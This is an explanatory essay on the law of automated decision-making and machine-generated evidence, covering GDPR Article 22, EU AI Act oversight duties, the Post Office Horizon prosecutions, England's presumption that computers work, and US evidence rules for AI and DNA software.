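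National governments resisted the rewording in the Council, where they negotiate EU laws. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early compromise that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A May draft from the Council, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), returned to the wording "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, but still seemed to allow a contract decision to be automated even when a human could have made it.

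The governments agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position. That should happen in February, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. For now, the original Article 22 remains in force.

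### Oversight even when a human decides

The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems whether or not a decision is "solely" automated. These systems include many of those used in benefits, credit, recruitment and policing. The duties apply even if a person makes every final decision, so adding a nominal reviewer does not remove them.

The Act does not treat some systems as high-risk if they only do narrow preparatory tasks, but this exception never covers a system that profiles people. Software that predicts which benefit claimants are dishonest would be profiling them, even if an officer reads every file.

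Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

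The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, which are the most likely users of the technology.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in many significant decisions, including decisions that a human made. This partly closes the gap in GDPR protection that can arise when a human reviews the system's output in name only.

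| | GDPR, Article 22 | UK Act of 2025 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | High-risk AI systems, whoever makes the final decision |
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Mostly allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, with oversight |
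| Software that only follows rules written by people | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Effect of a genuine reviewer | The article does not apply | The safeguards do not apply | The duties continue |

The AI Act's weakness is that a deployer can train its reviewers and give them formal authority, then assign them so much work that they have no time to use it. The National Law Review, a legal news site, argues that oversight must be substantive, so a reviewer must be able to assess an output critically and reverse it. Courts have not yet tested that view because the duties for these systems don't start until December 2027.

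### How much can the reviewer change?

A developer cannot tell from the words "meaningful" and "effective" what to build. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to make the difference precise with an idea from computability theory, the mathematical study of what a step-by-step procedure can work out. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their model, the outside source is the human reviewer, and a question is "real" only if the answer affects which results remain possible.

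They distinguish three main arrangements, applied here to a benefit office:

| Arrangement | What the reviewer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the program finish, or stop it | An officer can release or block a debt notice but not change it |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, at the end | An officer sees the evidence and decides whether there is a debt |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real questions along the way | An officer tells the program when a job ended and which record to trust, and it recalculates |

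Suppose the program turns a case *x* into a result *g*(*x*). Under trivial monitoring, the output is *g*(*x*) whoever the reviewer is, unless the reviewer stops the program. Under endpoint action, the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *f* is the reviewer's judgement, so two reviewers can reach different results from the same case. Under involved interaction, the program can query *f* repeatedly, and each answer can affect the next query.

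Chiodo and colleagues think Article 22 generally prohibits trivial monitoring when a decision significantly affects someone, and that regulators currently accept endpoint action as meaningful oversight. Under endpoint action, a reviewer who sees only a finished score may be unable to tell whether it depended on something improper, such as religion. They would prefer the law to encourage involved interaction, where a reviewer who answers the program's questions along the way could tell it to ignore such a factor.

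The classification describes a reviewer's formal power, which may differ from their practical power. An officer who can only block a debt notice can still protect an honest claimant, while an officer with full authority but only 30 seconds per file may change nothing, even though the classification counts this as endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that any of the three arrangements can fail in this way.

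They also find a trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it. With endpoint action, an investigator can see what the program produced and what the reviewer did with it, so it is fairly clear who did what, but the program's work remains one large black box. If the program asks 20 questions along the way, each question reveals something about its reasoning, and the process becomes a chain of smaller black boxes. But when the result is wrong, it may be hard to tell which answer or calculation caused the mistake.

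Chiodo and colleagues argue informally that this trade-off is unavoidable, but they do not derive it from their mathematics. An office might reduce it by recording every answer, then running the case again with one answer changed to see whether the debt disappeared. This would not always identify a single cause, because changing one answer might also change the program's later questions.

Clear responsibility can also be unfair. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Chiodo and colleagues treat this as a case of trivial monitoring. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before it. The operator had been looking down, not at the road, and prosecutors charged the operator, not Uber. Identifying the person who should have braked was easy, but it did not account for the late warning or for a job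 that required constant attention with almost nothing to do.

### Does a duty to review make bad systems look acceptable?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks lawmakers rely too heavily on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. An oversight rule can do harm by reassuring the public and letting an agency adopt a flawed system it could not otherwise have defended. When the system fails, the agency and the developer can blame the person overseeing it.

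Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would also have a chance to review and approve the plan. Experiments on automation bias support his doubts about reviewers, though not uniformly, since call screeners in Allegheny County did catch many wrong scores.

A defender of oversight rules can reply that a duty to review is testable. An auditor can measure how often reviewers override the system and how long they spend on each case. If the figures show that nobody really reviewed a decision, a regulator can treat it as automated.

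Override rates are useful only if the auditor also knows roughly how many outputs are wrong. In the earlier example, software flagged 5,850 of 100,000 benefit claims, and 4,950 of those flags were wrong. If reviewers overrode 5 percent of the flags, they would clear about 290 people. Even if all of them were honest, more than 4,600 honest claimants would remain flagged, so the review would be failing. But if 95 percent of the flags had been right, perfect reviewers could have had the same override rate. The office could estimate how many flags are wrong by fully investigating a random sample of them.

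Time per case is easier to interpret when it is very short. If reviewers can check a flag only by calling an employer, and the records show that they close most files within 40 seconds, they are not making the calls. At 20 minutes a file, checking all 5,850 flags would take 1,950 hours, more than one full-time officer works in a year. An auditor could compare that figure with the staffing budget without watching anyone work.

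Managers could manipulate both measures by telling staff to override one flag in ten, or to leave files open while they do something else. Planting cases with known answers is harder to game, as long as reviewers cannot recognise those cases.

This reply answers only part of Green's objection. Good figures could show that reviewers catch most mistakes, but not that the office should be using the system. Poor figures are of little help to people who have already lost their benefits, which is a reason to collect the figures in a pilot, before reviewers' approval has any consequences. Neither Article 22 nor the AI Act specifically requires a deployer to publish its override rate or its time per case.

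## Should courts presume that computers work correctly?

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must make the jury sure that the defendant is guilty. But courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption matters most when the main evidence is a figure that software produced. A defendant who cannot point to a fault in the software has to explain the figure another way, which an innocent person may be unable to do.

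### What the law required before 2000

The law used to be stricter. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to rely on a statement in a computer-produced document to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement was inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any faults could not have affected the document.

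Section 69 was easier to satisfy than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the prosecution used a shop's till rolls to show that nobody had paid for the goods. A store detective testified that the tills had been working. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the detective's testimony was enough, because a witness had to be familiar with the computer's operation but did not need to be a computer expert.

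In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacement. It thought that most computer errors were obvious or came from mistakes in data entry, which section 69 did little to catch. It also pointed out that someone relying on a document from another organisation's computer might not know how well that computer had been running. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in 2000. The Conservative peer Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for sub-postmasters, says the repeal happened partly because the Post Office wanted to make its own prosecutions easier, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, a transcript of a House of Lords debate.

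Courts filled the gap with a common-law presumption that they already applied to mechanical instruments such as traffic lights and speedometers. To rebut it, the defendant need only show that the software may have malfunctioned. The prosecution must then prove that it was working.

### How Horizon's shortfalls became convictions

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices as small businesses. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, software developed by Fujitsu. If the cash in a branch fell short of Horizon's balance, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to make up the difference, and could also bring a private prosecution for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and public prosecutors used Horizon data to prosecute more than 900 people. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases itself, so the organisation that deployed the software also investigated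 the shortfalls and prosecuted the people it blamed for them.

One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers argued that they could not defend her properly without more of Fujitsu's data, but the judge let the trial go ahead, and a jury convicted her in 2010. Shortly before the trial, staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office had discussed a bug that corrupted the accounts of about 60 branches, but nobody told the defence. Lord Arbuthnot reminded peers that Misra went to prison on her son's tenth birthday, when she was eight weeks pregnant.

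Misra's difficulty was circular. To rebut the presumption, she needed evidence of a fault, and that evidence was in error logs that Fujitsu kept. To persuade a judge to order their release, she needed to explain which logs mattered and why, but she had seen only a total that did not match her cash.

Horizon usually worked, but that did not help her either. Suppose a network has 10,000 branches. In one year, staff steal from 50 of them and a bug creates a false shortfall in another 25. The software is right about 99.75 percent of branches, but one in three of the shortfalls it reports is false, much as most fraud flags were wrong in the earlier benefits example. A presumption that makes sense for a typical reading is therefore weaker for the readings that lead to prosecution.

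Sub-postmasters got to see the evidence only when 555 of them sued the Post Office. The Computer Weekly article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* says the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was to blame. In 2019 the High Court, which had Fujitsu's log of known errors in evidence, found that bugs had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems, and had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a definite loss. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

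### Section 69 did not protect the Capture defendants

The repeal of section 69 cannot explain all of this, because the Post Office had also prosecuted people before the repeal. In the 1990s some branches used Capture, an accounting program that ran on individual computers. Kroll, a consultancy working for the government, concluded in 2024 that Capture was reasonably likely to cause shortfalls.

In March 2026, Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigns with Lord Arbuthnot, said he thought there were fewer than 30 of these cases (*Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said that the government had agreed to pay compensation, but that the 2024 statute did not cover Capture. He also said that the first case was on its way to the Court of Appeal. The woman convicted in it had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the appeal, which the Post Office was opposing.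 *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that in June an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

Section 69 was in force throughout the years when branches used Capture, so the prosecution should have had to show that the program was working before relying on its documents. The Capture cases show that people could be convicted on faulty accounts while section 69 was law. They do not prove that it was useless, because some defendants may have pleaded guilty, or their lawyers may never have raised the point.

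Another reason to doubt that section 69 would have stopped the Horizon prosecutions is that Fujitsu already had a standard assurance that closely matched the one the section required. In the 2019 trial, a Fujitsu witness said in a written statement that the system had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the data. The judge found that this was Fujitsu's standard form of words. It was almost exactly the wording of section 69, which had been repealed nearly 20 years earlier.

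### What might replace the presumption

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and what could practicably replace it. The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud detection software. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, in which the ministry included text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of a phone's contents.

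The distinction is sensible for a text message, where the dispute is usually about who sent it, but less convincing for a breathalyser, which calculates a result from what its sensor detects. The better reason for leaving breathalysers out is that the police can use only approved models, whereas no public body had approved Horizon in that way.

Restoring section 69 is the simplest option and would put the burden back on the prosecution. But the experience with Capture and Fujitsu's standard assurance suggests that a court would also have to ask for something more specific than a statement that the computer was working.

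In 2021, at the ministry's invitation, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists and lawyers proposed a two-stage test. In the first stage, the party relying on the computer would hand over its records of known bugs and evidence that it managed the system soundly, such as audits and records of how it handled errors and changes. If those documents were missing or gave grounds for doubt, that party would have to prove in the second stage that the faults had not affected the evidence. In Misra's case this would have removed the circularity, because she would have received the error log without having to know what was in it. The test would still have depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu handing over a complete log, but falsifying years of error reports is harder than signing a standard paragraph and would leave more evidence of dishonesty.

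PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes a three-tier test that would scale scrutiny to a technology's complexity, its transparency and how closely regulators oversee it. The test would also move the burden to the prosecution and its expert witnesses, because a defendant cannot be expected to explain an algorithm that even a software expert finds difficult. A till might then need very little proof, while a machine learning model whose developer kept it secret would need a great deal. However, somebody would have to assign each system to a tier before anyone had examined it closely, and might choose the wrong one. Horizon, for example, could have looked like ordinary bookkeeping software and received little scrutiny.

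### The case for keeping it

Computer evidence is now part of almost every criminal case. In early 2026, Baroness Levitt, the justice minister in the Lords, gave examples including emails, medical records from GP surgeries, printouts from the vehicle licensing agency and defendants' own criminal records. She warned that the courts could come to a "standstill" if prosecutors had to prove that each computer had been working. Most of that effort would be wasted, since nobody disputes the great majority of these records.

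Ministers in the previous and current governments had made a similar argument in 2024. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on technology, replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it is all the more important that the law can test it. Delay is a good reason not to demand proof about records that nobody disputes, but it isn't a good reason to presume that a disputed record is right.

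Levitt saw a better case for limiting the reform to convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence. This would exempt routine records, but it might not have covered every Horizon defendant. Some sub-postmasters had signed off accounts they knew did not balance, because they could not otherwise open the branch the next day. They then pleaded guilty to false accounting. A prosecutor could have argued that the case rested on the signature and the plea, even though both existed only because of Horizon's figure.

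Another argument is that the real problem was the failure to disclose evidence, not the presumption. The New Law Journal reported in January 2025 that the ministry attributed the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which stopped sub-postmasters from challenging Horizon. The law already required prosecutors to give the defence material that might help it. If the Post Office had obeyed that law, Misra's lawyers would have learned about the bug and could have rebutted the presumption.

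This is probably true of her case, and it is consistent with *Hamilton*, which turned on the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure. But the presumption also weakens disclosure, because an investigator who can presume that the software worked has little reason to look for its faults, and cannot disclose a problem that nobody has looked for. If the prosecution had to prove reliability, it would lose the evidence when it produced no proof. Under the presumption, it keeps the evidence unless the defence discovers what is missing, which took years in the Horizon cases.

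### The 2026 amendment and the missing rule

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of the civil liberties group Liberty, tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Her first attempt, Amendment 61, would have reinstated section 69. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from a legal reform charity, supported it, citing the future risk from AI and deepfakes as well as Horizon. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after Levitt objected that it was too broad.

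On 10 March 2026 she returned with Amendment 21, which took account of that objection. According to Parallel Parliament, it would have removed the common-law presumption and made computer evidence admissible in any of three situations:

- Nobody challenges the evidence.
- The court thinks that nobody could reasonably challenge it.
- The court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable.

Rules of court would have had to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence, and to list what a court should consider when judging its reliability and weight. Courts would have admitted an undisputed text message as easily as they do now. The weakness is that a defendant has to know there is something to challenge. A sub-postmaster who believed the Post Office's claim that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon might not have known.

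Lord Arbuthnot told the House that he had met Levitt and thought she was determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, rather than legislation. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, although he said this would leave in place the "absurdity" of presuming that computers are reliable. Kidron called it a quick fix and asked how a defendant would make a case without proper access to the system. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law on 29 April without it.

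Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, considered a draft. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working. The committee approved the draft, with adjustments, so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debate.

The draft is much narrower than Amendment 21. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft's purpose as encouraging compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility. Those conditions are in sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers business records that contain people's statements. When a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, section 129 requires proof that the information was accurate.

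A Horizon account could contain both information a clerk had typed in, such as the sale of a book of stamps, and figures the software had calculated, such as the balance. Section 129 would have required the prosecution to prove that the clerk typed the right amount, but not that Horizon then added up correctly. The section expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Better compliance with it could catch errors in the data clerks entered, but the errors that mattered most in Horizon were in the software.

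The committee signed its next set of amendments in June without including even this limited rule. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, contain nothing on computer evidence. It is unclear whether the committee has made the rule since. The presumption remains because neither Parliament nor the courts have removed it.

### What France, Germany and India require

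Supporters of reform say that other countries manage without such a generous presumption. Before the March debate, Levitt sent Lord Arbuthnot a letter comparing several of these countries, and Arbuthnot summarised it for the House. His summary is broadly right about India but overstates how strict France and Germany are.

| Country | Lord Arbuthnot's summary | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
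| France | Digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered | The Civil Code requires electronic documents to have a known author and protected integrity, but criminal courts may generally accept any form of evidence and weigh it freely |
| Germany | Systems must meet formal test protocols | Measuring devices such as speed cameras need official approval and calibration, but there is no general test for software, and criminal courts weigh evidence freely |
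| India | A strict statutory process must authenticate evidence | Electronic records need a certificate, and the computer must have been operating properly or its faults must not have affected the record |

Germany has something like a presumption for speed cameras. If the police used an approved and calibrated device correctly, a court can accept the reading without examining how the device works, unless there are specific signs of an error. But the device must pass tests first, and in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a driver's right to a fair trial can include access to measurement data that are not in the court file. Horizon had passed no comparable test, and defendants in the Horizon cases could not see the data.

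India's law is the closest to section 69. Mondaq's *Admissibility and Authentication of Electronic Evidence under the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023* explains that the certificate must identify the record, how it was produced and the device involved. The Supreme Court has also stressed the need to disclose a hash value, which is a string of characters calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash is a good check against tampering, but it doesn't show whether the file was accurate to begin with, so a false Horizon balance would still have had a valid hash.

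None of the three offers Britain a complete model for complex accounting software, and the United States has not settled on one either. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for now on a proposed federal rule for machine evidence. Still, Lord Arbuthnot is right that criminal justice in these countries still functions. Germany's approach to speed cameras shows how a court can avoid examining every device while giving a defendant a realistic way to challenge one.

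### When software decides what the defence sees

If proper disclosure is the main protection against a faulty computer, how prosecutors find the material to disclose matters. In July 2026 the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced government plans to let AI do part of this work. Police officers currently review and summarise each file that could be relevant. Under the plans, software would identify and sort millions of files. A new national centre, PoliceAI, will also test tools that write the summaries, with the aim of using them in every force in 2027.

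The average fraud case contains more than four million documents, and no team of officers can read all of them carefully. Software might well find an error report that a tired officer would miss.

But an omission would be hard to detect. Suppose that 400 of four million documents would help the defence, and that the software finds 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. Officers would have about 40,000 documents to check instead of four million, but 20 useful ones would go unread, and these could include the only report of the bug that caused the shortfall.

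The police would learn little from checking a sample of the unread documents. Even if the software had missed half of the useful documents, a random sample of 10,000 unread ones would contain none of those about 60 percent of the time. The police would learn more by planting known documents, like the planted cases used to test reviewers, but only about the kinds of document that somebody thought to plant. Letting the defence propose its own searches would help to check for other kinds.

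Summaries pose a similar risk. The defence often has to rely on short descriptions to decide which documents to request. If an engineer's email says that the system has been duplicating transactions, but the software summarises it as "correspondence about system maintenance", a defence lawyer may not ask for it.

None of the proposals for computer evidence covers documents that the software fails to flag. Section 69 and Amendment 21 both concern evidence that a party puts before a court, and these documents never get there. The Home Office has promised rigorous testing, national standards and a forum of police, judges, prosecutors and officials to oversee the technology, but it did not say in its announcement how many relevant documents a tool may miss.

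The software can also sort only what investigators have collected. In the Horizon cases, Fujitsu held many of the most important records, and a better search of the Post Office's own files would not have found a log that nobody had asked Fujitsu for.

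## What must be shown before a machine's conclusion counts as evidence?

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, contain no equivalent of the English presumption that computers work correctly. They clearly require a good deal from a human expert, but it is much less clear what they require when a machine reaches the same conclusion and no expert presents it.

### The gap between Rules 702 and 901

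If a patient sues a doctor for missing a tumour, and a radiologist testifies that the tumour was visible on the scan, Rule 702 applies. The patient's lawyers must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to this case. Lawyers call this the *Daubert* test, after a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to consider testing, peer review and error rates, among other things. If the judge allows the testimony, the doctor's lawyers can cross-examine the radiologist in front of the jury.

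The patient's lawyers might instead offer a report from diagnostic software without calling an expert. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* says the committee responsible for the rules used this example. Rule 702 applies to witnesses, and a printout is not obviously a witness. The report may therefore need only to be relevant and to be authenticated under Rule 901, which requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the report is what the lawyers claim it is.

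Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a machine's output by describing the process behind it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". The judge need only decide that a jury could reasonably find the system accurate, even if the judge is not persuaded that it is. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can replace a live witness.

A recent mail theft case shows how little a court may require. Papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describe *United States v Gafford* (2025), in which a woman suspected that someone was taking her mail. She put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself and followed it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tried it once before, on a package to her brother. An appeals court held that this satisfied Rule 901(b)(9). Daniel Capra, the law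 professor who drafts rules for the committee, commented that such a foundation is enough only because the standard is so low. The AirTag probably gave the right location, but one successful trial is almost no evidence of how often a device is wrong.

The rule against hearsay generally keeps out statements made outside court, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but it covers only statements by people, not a machine's conclusions. In 2015 a federal appeals court held for this reason that a map marker Google Earth had placed from GPS coordinates was not hearsay.

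### What could replace cross-examination

Courts cross-examine witnesses because a person may lie, speak ambiguously, misperceive, misremember or reason badly. In her 2017 article "Machine Testimony", Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that software has similar weaknesses, which a jury cannot see from the output. The table gives examples.

| Problem with a witness | What cross-examination might reveal | Similar problem in software |
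|---|---|---|
| Lying | A motive, or an earlier statement that differs | A developer builds it to mislead, as Volkswagen did with engine software that cut emissions only during official tests |
| Ambiguity | What the witness meant | The output omits something the reader needs, such as a margin of error |
| Misperception, poor memory or bad reasoning | Poor light, a long delay or a weak inference | A typing error, a coding mistake or an assumption that does not fit the case |

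An oath has no effect on a program, and a jury can't judge its demeanour. Roth therefore proposed other safeguards, which would vary with the machine. The opposing side could get access to the program before trial and run it with different inputs. It could see the program's earlier results in the same case, much as it can see a witness's earlier statements. It could call the programmer or operator to testify. Judges could warn juries about particular weaknesses, and for some machines the law could require corroboration.

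Rerunning the program with different assumptions is the closest equivalent to cross-examination. If an analyst told it to assume that three people had touched a gun, the defence could try four. If the result changed a lot, the jury ought to know that it depends on that assumption. But this takes access to the program and someone who knows what to try, and a poor defendant may have neither.

### Two programs and one DNA sample

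Such assumptions can matter a great deal in DNA software. A swab from a gun or a door handle often contains DNA from several people. The laboratory examines about 20 locations in the DNA. Each person has at most two variants at each location, and the variants detected appear as peaks on a graph. With several contributors, the peaks overlap. If there is very little DNA, a variant may be missing or a stray one may appear. Probabilistic genotyping software tries many combinations of possible contributors and calculates how well each would explain the peaks.

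It reports the result as a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of these peaks if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of these peaks if the suspect did not

A ratio of 1,000 means that the peaks would be 1,000 times as likely if the suspect had contributed as if the suspect had not. The odds that the suspect contributed also depend on the rest of the evidence, so they are not necessarily 1,000 to 1. They equal the odds before the DNA result multiplied by the ratio.

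In a 2023 case study, William Thompson, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, compared the results of two leading programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, on the same DNA evidence in a federal criminal case. Both programs supported the view that the suspect was not a contributor to the DNA. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favor of that view, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on which population it used for comparison.

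Both programs' results favored the suspect, but the gap between them could easily change a verdict. Suppose the other evidence made it 99 percent likely, or odds of 99 to 1, that the suspect had left DNA on the item. Dividing those odds by one program's figure of 24 leaves about 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance that the suspect contributed. Dividing them by the other's figure of 1.2 million leaves odds of about 12,000 to 1 that the suspect did not contribute.

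Thompson traced the difference to several technical choices. The programs modelled the data differently, used different thresholds for separating real peaks from background noise, and reached different estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed. TrueAllele also used an ad hoc procedure at some locations. Small differences grow because the software multiplies the ratios from all the locations. Two programs that differed only by a factor of two at each of 20 locations would produce final results that differed by a factor of about a million.

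In a New York murder case, the DNA analysis program TrueAllele produced no statistical support for linking Nick Hillary to DNA from under the victim's fingernails, but another program, STRmix, did. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and later acquitted Hillary.

Nobody can tell from a real case which program was right, because nobody knows for certain whose DNA was in the sample. Laboratories therefore validate the software on mixtures they have made themselves. If a program's ratios are correct, a true contributor should get a misleading ratio of *x* or more in favour of exclusion at most once in *x* samples. This is because such a ratio means the peaks are at least *x* times as probable if the person did not contribute as if they did, and the probabilities of all such results for a non-contributor cannot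 add up to more than 1.

A laboratory could check a ratio of 24 with a few hundred mixtures, since no more than about 4 percent of true contributors should get a ratio that large. Checking a ratio of 1.2 million the same way would take millions of mixtures. The larger ratio may be stronger evidence, but it relies much more on the model and much less on direct testing.

### What courts have let the defence inspect

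The programs' developers have often treated their source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a trade secret. American courts have disagreed about whether defendants may see it.

In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge who now sits on the evidence rules committee, ordered New York City's medical examiner to give the defence the code for its Forensic Statistical Tool. A defence expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations without alerting the user. In *State v Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order, along with bug reports, change logs and testing records. A federal court in Pennsylvania also ordered access to TrueAllele's code that year. The code runs to about 170,000 lines, and one estimate in *Pickett* was that a full review would take more than eight years.

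Other courts have refused to order disclosure of the code. A California appeals court protected TrueAllele's code as a trade secret in 2015. In 2022, New York's highest court upheld a conviction based partly on TrueAllele, although the defence had not seen the code. It rejected the argument that this violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses.

Reading the code can reveal a mistake such as the dropped data, but finding out how often the program is wrong on faint mixtures from four people requires validation studies with test samples that resemble the one in the case. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to President Obama found that STRmix and TrueAllele appeared reliable for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. It found little published evidence about more complex mixtures.

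Courts have since gone beyond that range. In *United States v Gissantaner* (2021), STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million for a man who had supposedly supplied 7 percent of the DNA on a gun. The trial judge excluded the evidence, but an appeals court reversed the decision, citing more than 50 published articles on the software. In one study, STRmix had correctly excluded non-contributors 99.1 percent of the time. Most of its errors involved low ratios, so the overall rate is little help in judging a ratio of 49 million. The software's performance when someone's share is as small as 7 percent was more relevant.

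In all these cases, experts were available to explain the software's results to the court. Rule 702 or a similar state rule therefore applied, and the judges could at least require proof of reliability.

### What Rule 707 would require

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wants to know whether judges need the same power when no expert testifies. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and Rule 702 would have applied to a witness giving the same evidence. A court could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", and the committee's explanatory note gave thermometers and electronic scales as examples.

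The committee voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed. It received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. In Capra's summary of the 59 comments that addressed the rule, three supported it without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, reasoning that AI output often functions like expert testimony.

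On 7 May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to advance the rule. Its members wanted technical experts and lawyers to examine a substantially revised draft first. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out that draft. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee. In June the Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committee, left the rule for further study.

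| | Draft published in 2025 | Revised draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" | The product of artificial intelligence |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |
| Expert to establish reliability | Not required, though the note expected it to be hard to do without one | Ordinarily required, but a court may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances |
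| Warning the other side | Mentioned only in the note | Required |

Under the revised note, a judge should consider whether the training data represents the population in the case and whether the system has been validated in similar circumstances. The judge should also ask whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to the system, and whether the opposing side has been told enough about how it works. The Post Office would have struggled to answer several of these questions about Horizon.

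Even under the revised draft, the expert would only have to satisfy the judge and might never appear before the jury. The committee considered also requiring an expert at trial, but members preferred the more flexible version. The note acknowledges that the inability to cross-examine is a concern, and suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. According to the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, an earlier version of this warning also told jurors not to assume that the evidence was unreliable.

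### Does a system have to be explainable?

A judge can ask a radiologist to explain an opinion, but often nobody can fully explain how a machine learning model reached a result. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argued in a 2024 law review article that courts should usually exclude such results. Their examples included a model that identified horses by detecting a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures, and another that told huskies from wolves by detecting snow in the background. Both gave correct answers until the tag or the snow was missing, so their past accuracy was a poor guide to a new case.

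In a 2025 article, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney were more willing to rely on testing. They cited the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who asked whether a passenger would prefer a new aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it was safe or one that had completed 100 safe flights. But Feigenson and Carney thought suitable independent tests of generative AI did not yet exist, and that without them courts should probably exclude its output.

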